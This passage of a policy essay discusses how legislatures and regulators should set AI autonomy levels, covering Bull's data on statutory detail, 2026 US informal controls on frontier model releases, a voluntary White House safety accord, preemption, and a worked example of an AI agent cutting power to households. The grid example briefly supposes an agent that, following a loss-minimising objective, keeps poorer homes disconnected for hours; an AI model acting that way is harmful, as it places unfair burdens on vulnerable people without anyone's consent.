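Bull is more optimistic about federal statutes. He collected the major rules that agencies issued in 2014 and 2018, most of which have an economic impact of over $100 million a year, and rated the statutory provisions that the agencies cited as their authority. Of his 23 measures, 17 concern procedure and three concern the level of detail. He rated detail as high for a number that officials can check, such as a maximum concentration of carbon dioxide, medium for a restriction in words, and low for a phrase like "in the public interest".

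| What the provision specifies | High detail | Medium detail | Low detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal of the regulation | 4.7% | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Whom or what it covers | 7.9% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| How strict it may be | 7.4% | 28.8% | 63.7% |

Bull concludes that Congress gives at least reasonably detailed instructions about half the time. He argues that it could therefore always do so, and that when it doesn't, it is unwilling rather than unable. His publisher, the Pacific Legal Foundation, litigates against broad delegations, and the report supports the foundation's position in court, which is a good reason to look closely at his categories.

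An instruction to protect the public against "unreasonable risks" is enough to put a provision in the medium category. A law that told an AI Office to prevent unreasonable risks from autonomous systems would therefore count as reasonably detailed, even though the office would still have to decide whether software may refuse a mortgage. Nearly two-thirds of the provisions gave almost no guidance on strictness, the closest of the three measures to an autonomy ceiling.

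Bull's finding that Congress gives specific instructions half the time is also weak evidence that it could always do so. The sample contains only laws that Congress passed and agencies then used. If Congress is specific when members agree and vague when they don't, demanding detail everywhere might produce fewer laws rather than better ones. Bull accepts this possibility but thinks it matters less because the states could act instead. His figures do disprove the claim that Congress can't give specific instructions, and the energy law suggests that it can do so even on technical subjects.

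### When nobody has made a rule

In 2026 the US government intervened in the release of the most capable AI models without a statute written for the purpose or a published rule. The interventions were more about when companies may release a model than how far it may act alone, but they show who decides when formal procedures produce no statute or rule.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asks officials to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A classified process tests the models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises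 compulsory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable. The public lost all access until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested the limited release. The government approved a wider launch in July.

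The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company would be unwise to treat a government request as optional. The center is a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much closer to the political right, gives nearly the same description. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

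The administration could reply that nobody ordered OpenAI to do anything, and that a model which can break into computer systems may be too dangerous to release while Congress debates. The Center for American Progress accepts part of this, saying that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president might need a temporary power to restrict a model. But it objects to secrecy and sole control, because officials could favour a friendly company, or give one political party early access to a powerful model, and outsiders might never find out. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a later article by the same author, reports that the framework was still unpublished in October and that it was unclear which models it covered.

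Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed compulsory licensing without a statute, and that courts would have quickly stopped it. Even if that is correct, it may offer little protection, because courts apply the non-delegation and major questions doctrines when somebody sues over a statute or an agency's claim of power. When a company agrees to a request, there may be no order to challenge, and customers who have to wait for a product would struggle to find a legal claim. An informal request can therefore achieve much of what a licensing rule would, with less risk of a court challenge.

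The White House accord of 29 September also relies on agreement. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, stop the models from breaking into systems, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes him calling it "almost like a constitution", but the companies can simply leave the accord, unlike people bound by a constitution.

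The companies have since added deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies write the standards themselves. The promise about breaking into systems limits what an agent may do alone, but the accord doesn't set an autonomy level for any task.

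The accord is still better than nothing, because an auditor may find a fault that the company missed, and critics can quote a published promise. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Until such rules exist, a family harmed by an agent can't sue anyone for breaking the accord.

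### Congress or the states

In the United States, choosing legislatures over regulators leaves open whether Congress or the states should act. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress, not the states, must control a technology central to national security and foreign relations. Their argument is persuasive for a frontier model's hacking abilities, since a model released in one state is available in all of them, but less so for autonomy in particular jobs. States license doctors and therapists and run most benefit offices, and an Ohio rule about who signs a refusal of benefits has no effect on foreign policy.

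Companies complain about the cost of complying with many different laws. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 was meant to protect them from this. If one state requires approval of every action and another requires it only for refusals, a developer that sells one product nationwide can often comply by offering both settings and letting deployers choose, much as they already choose permissions. The burden is much heavier when states require different designs or different tests of the same model.

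Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The law firm Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create federal rules and temporarily preempt some state AI laws. It also reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. States keep legislating on chatbots and automated decisions, according to Duball.

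Preemption would do the most harm if Congress replaced the states' rules with vague ones, because no legislature would then have decided the autonomy level. A federal law could avoid this by setting minimum safeguards and letting states require more human involvement. Companies would then face different rules only where a state had chosen stronger protections. Federal regulation also has limits. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave only a narrow path for regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

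### Ways to divide the decision

A legislature can use several techniques to keep the main choices and leave the rest to others, without writing a complete code or giving a blank authorisation.

Bans and ceilings suit choices that shouldn't depend on current test results. Examples are the Senate's proposed ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon and the hypothetical rule that no system may refuse a benefit without an official's approval. Anyone can read such a rule and know what it forbids. But the rule can stay in force after the reasons for it are gone, so legislators should limit it to the act they want to prevent and avoid describing the software.

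Criteria are better when the answer will change, but they must be binding, like the two in the hypothetical benefits law, and not just a list of factors to consider. A statute that lets a system act alone only if it makes serious errors no more often than trained staff would also have to define "serious".

Requiring a regulator to publish information about its choices lets outsiders check them. Only 12% of the provisions that Bull examined required some public disclosure of the regulatory process, and about 22% required a public report. The law could require a regulator to publish each autonomy level, the evidence for it and the error rates in actual use. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since publishing a threshold for hacking ability could help people evade it, but a committee of legislators can still read the secret details in an annex.

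An expiry date forces the legislature to reconsider a provision. Bull found expiry dates in fewer than 5% of provisions, and he cites Idaho, which let all its regulations lapse and restored those it still needed. But a divided legislature may let a good safeguard lapse because its members can't agree. It can avoid this by putting the expiry date on the permission for autonomy, not on the safeguard. If members then fail to act, the permission lapses and a person normally has to approve the decisions again.

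Legislators can also keep a say over individual rules. Under a veto, a regulator's rule takes effect unless the legislature rejects it, as with the European Commission's additions to its high-risk list. This is difficult in the United States because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote of one house. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. If approval is required instead, a rule has no force until the legislature passes it. That gives members more control but lets them block a useful change by doing nothing. A sensible compromise would require approval only when a regulator wants to raise autonomy above a stated level.

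Finally, the law can leave deployers and users free to choose less autonomy than it permits. A cautious hospital can keep a doctor's signature that the regulator no longer requires, and a claimant can ask for a human official. This freedom has few drawbacks when the choice mainly affects the person who makes it.

### An AI agent that cuts off households

Imagine a region with a million homes, each using two kilowatts on a very hot afternoon. A power station fails, and for five hours the grid is 400 megawatts short. If nobody reduces demand within ten minutes, the whole region may lose power. The grid company therefore has to switch off 200,000 homes at a time. It wants an AI agent to choose the homes and disconnect them through their smart meters.

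Grids already use automatic relays that disconnect whole districts in an emergency. The agent would differ by choosing among households, and a person can't make that choice well in the time available. Even if a controller chose among 100 districts of 2,000 homes each instead of individual homes, she would have six seconds for each district. The legislature therefore has a good reason to allow the agent to act at the observer level.

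If the agent gets no other instructions, whoever writes its objective decides who loses power. Suppose the company tells it to minimise financial losses, and an hour without power costs a rich household €12 and a poor one €6. To meet that objective, the agent would keep 200,000 poorer homes switched off for all five hours, although no voter would have agreed to this.

A statute could divide the decision like this:

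| Who | What they fix |
|---|---|
| Legislature | The agent may act alone only in a declared emergency. It must rotate the cuts, with no home off for more than two hours. It may not cut off homes on a medical register or use income or payment history. |
| Energy regulator | The shortage that counts as an emergency, the tests the agent must pass, and who qualifies for the register |
| Grid company | Which agent to buy, and whether to use it or a less autonomous method |
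| Developer | A working stop control, complete logs, and notice before it changes the model |
| Households | Whether to register a medical need, or to volunteer for earlier cuts in return for payment |

The company must publish which districts lost power, for how long and why, within a week of each emergency. The permission expires after three years, and the regulator needs parliament's approval to extend the two-hour limit.

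The medical exemption adds little to other households' power cuts. The shortage requires a million household-hours without power, which is one hour each if everyone takes a turn. If 40,000 homes are on the medical register, each of the others loses about 62 and a half minutes. Ordinary households can't have the same right to opt out, because if 300,000 did so, the remaining 700,000 would lose almost 86 minutes each. Letting people choose less autonomy for the AI works for a family that wants an official to read its claim, but on a shared grid, each household that opts out lengthens the cuts for the others.

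The exemption protects only people who have registered, so it could miss somebody who brought an oxygen machine home from hospital yesterday. The regulator could require hospitals to register patients before discharge. The company might also declare emergencies too readily, because cutting off homes is cheaper than buying reserve power. A compulsory payment to every household that loses power would reduce that temptation.

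The two-hour limit could become dangerous. In a worse crisis, with a shortage of 800 megawatts for ten hours, the homes that aren't exempt would each have to go without power for more than four hours. The agent would have to break the law or let the grid collapse, and parliament couldn't vote in time. The statute should let a named official suspend the limit for a day, who must then report the reasons to parliament. This returns some of the decision to the executive, but under conditions that parliament sets and can check.

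The expiry date needs similar care. If the permission for benefit claims lapsed, officials would go back to approving refusals, which is slow but fairly safe. If the grid agent's permission lapsed in July, controllers would go back to choosing which districts to cut off, with six seconds for each, or to relays that can't keep the power on for a home with a ventilator. Parliament could set the expiry date in a season of low demand and require the regulator to report a year before it, giving members time to renew the permission or prepare another plan.
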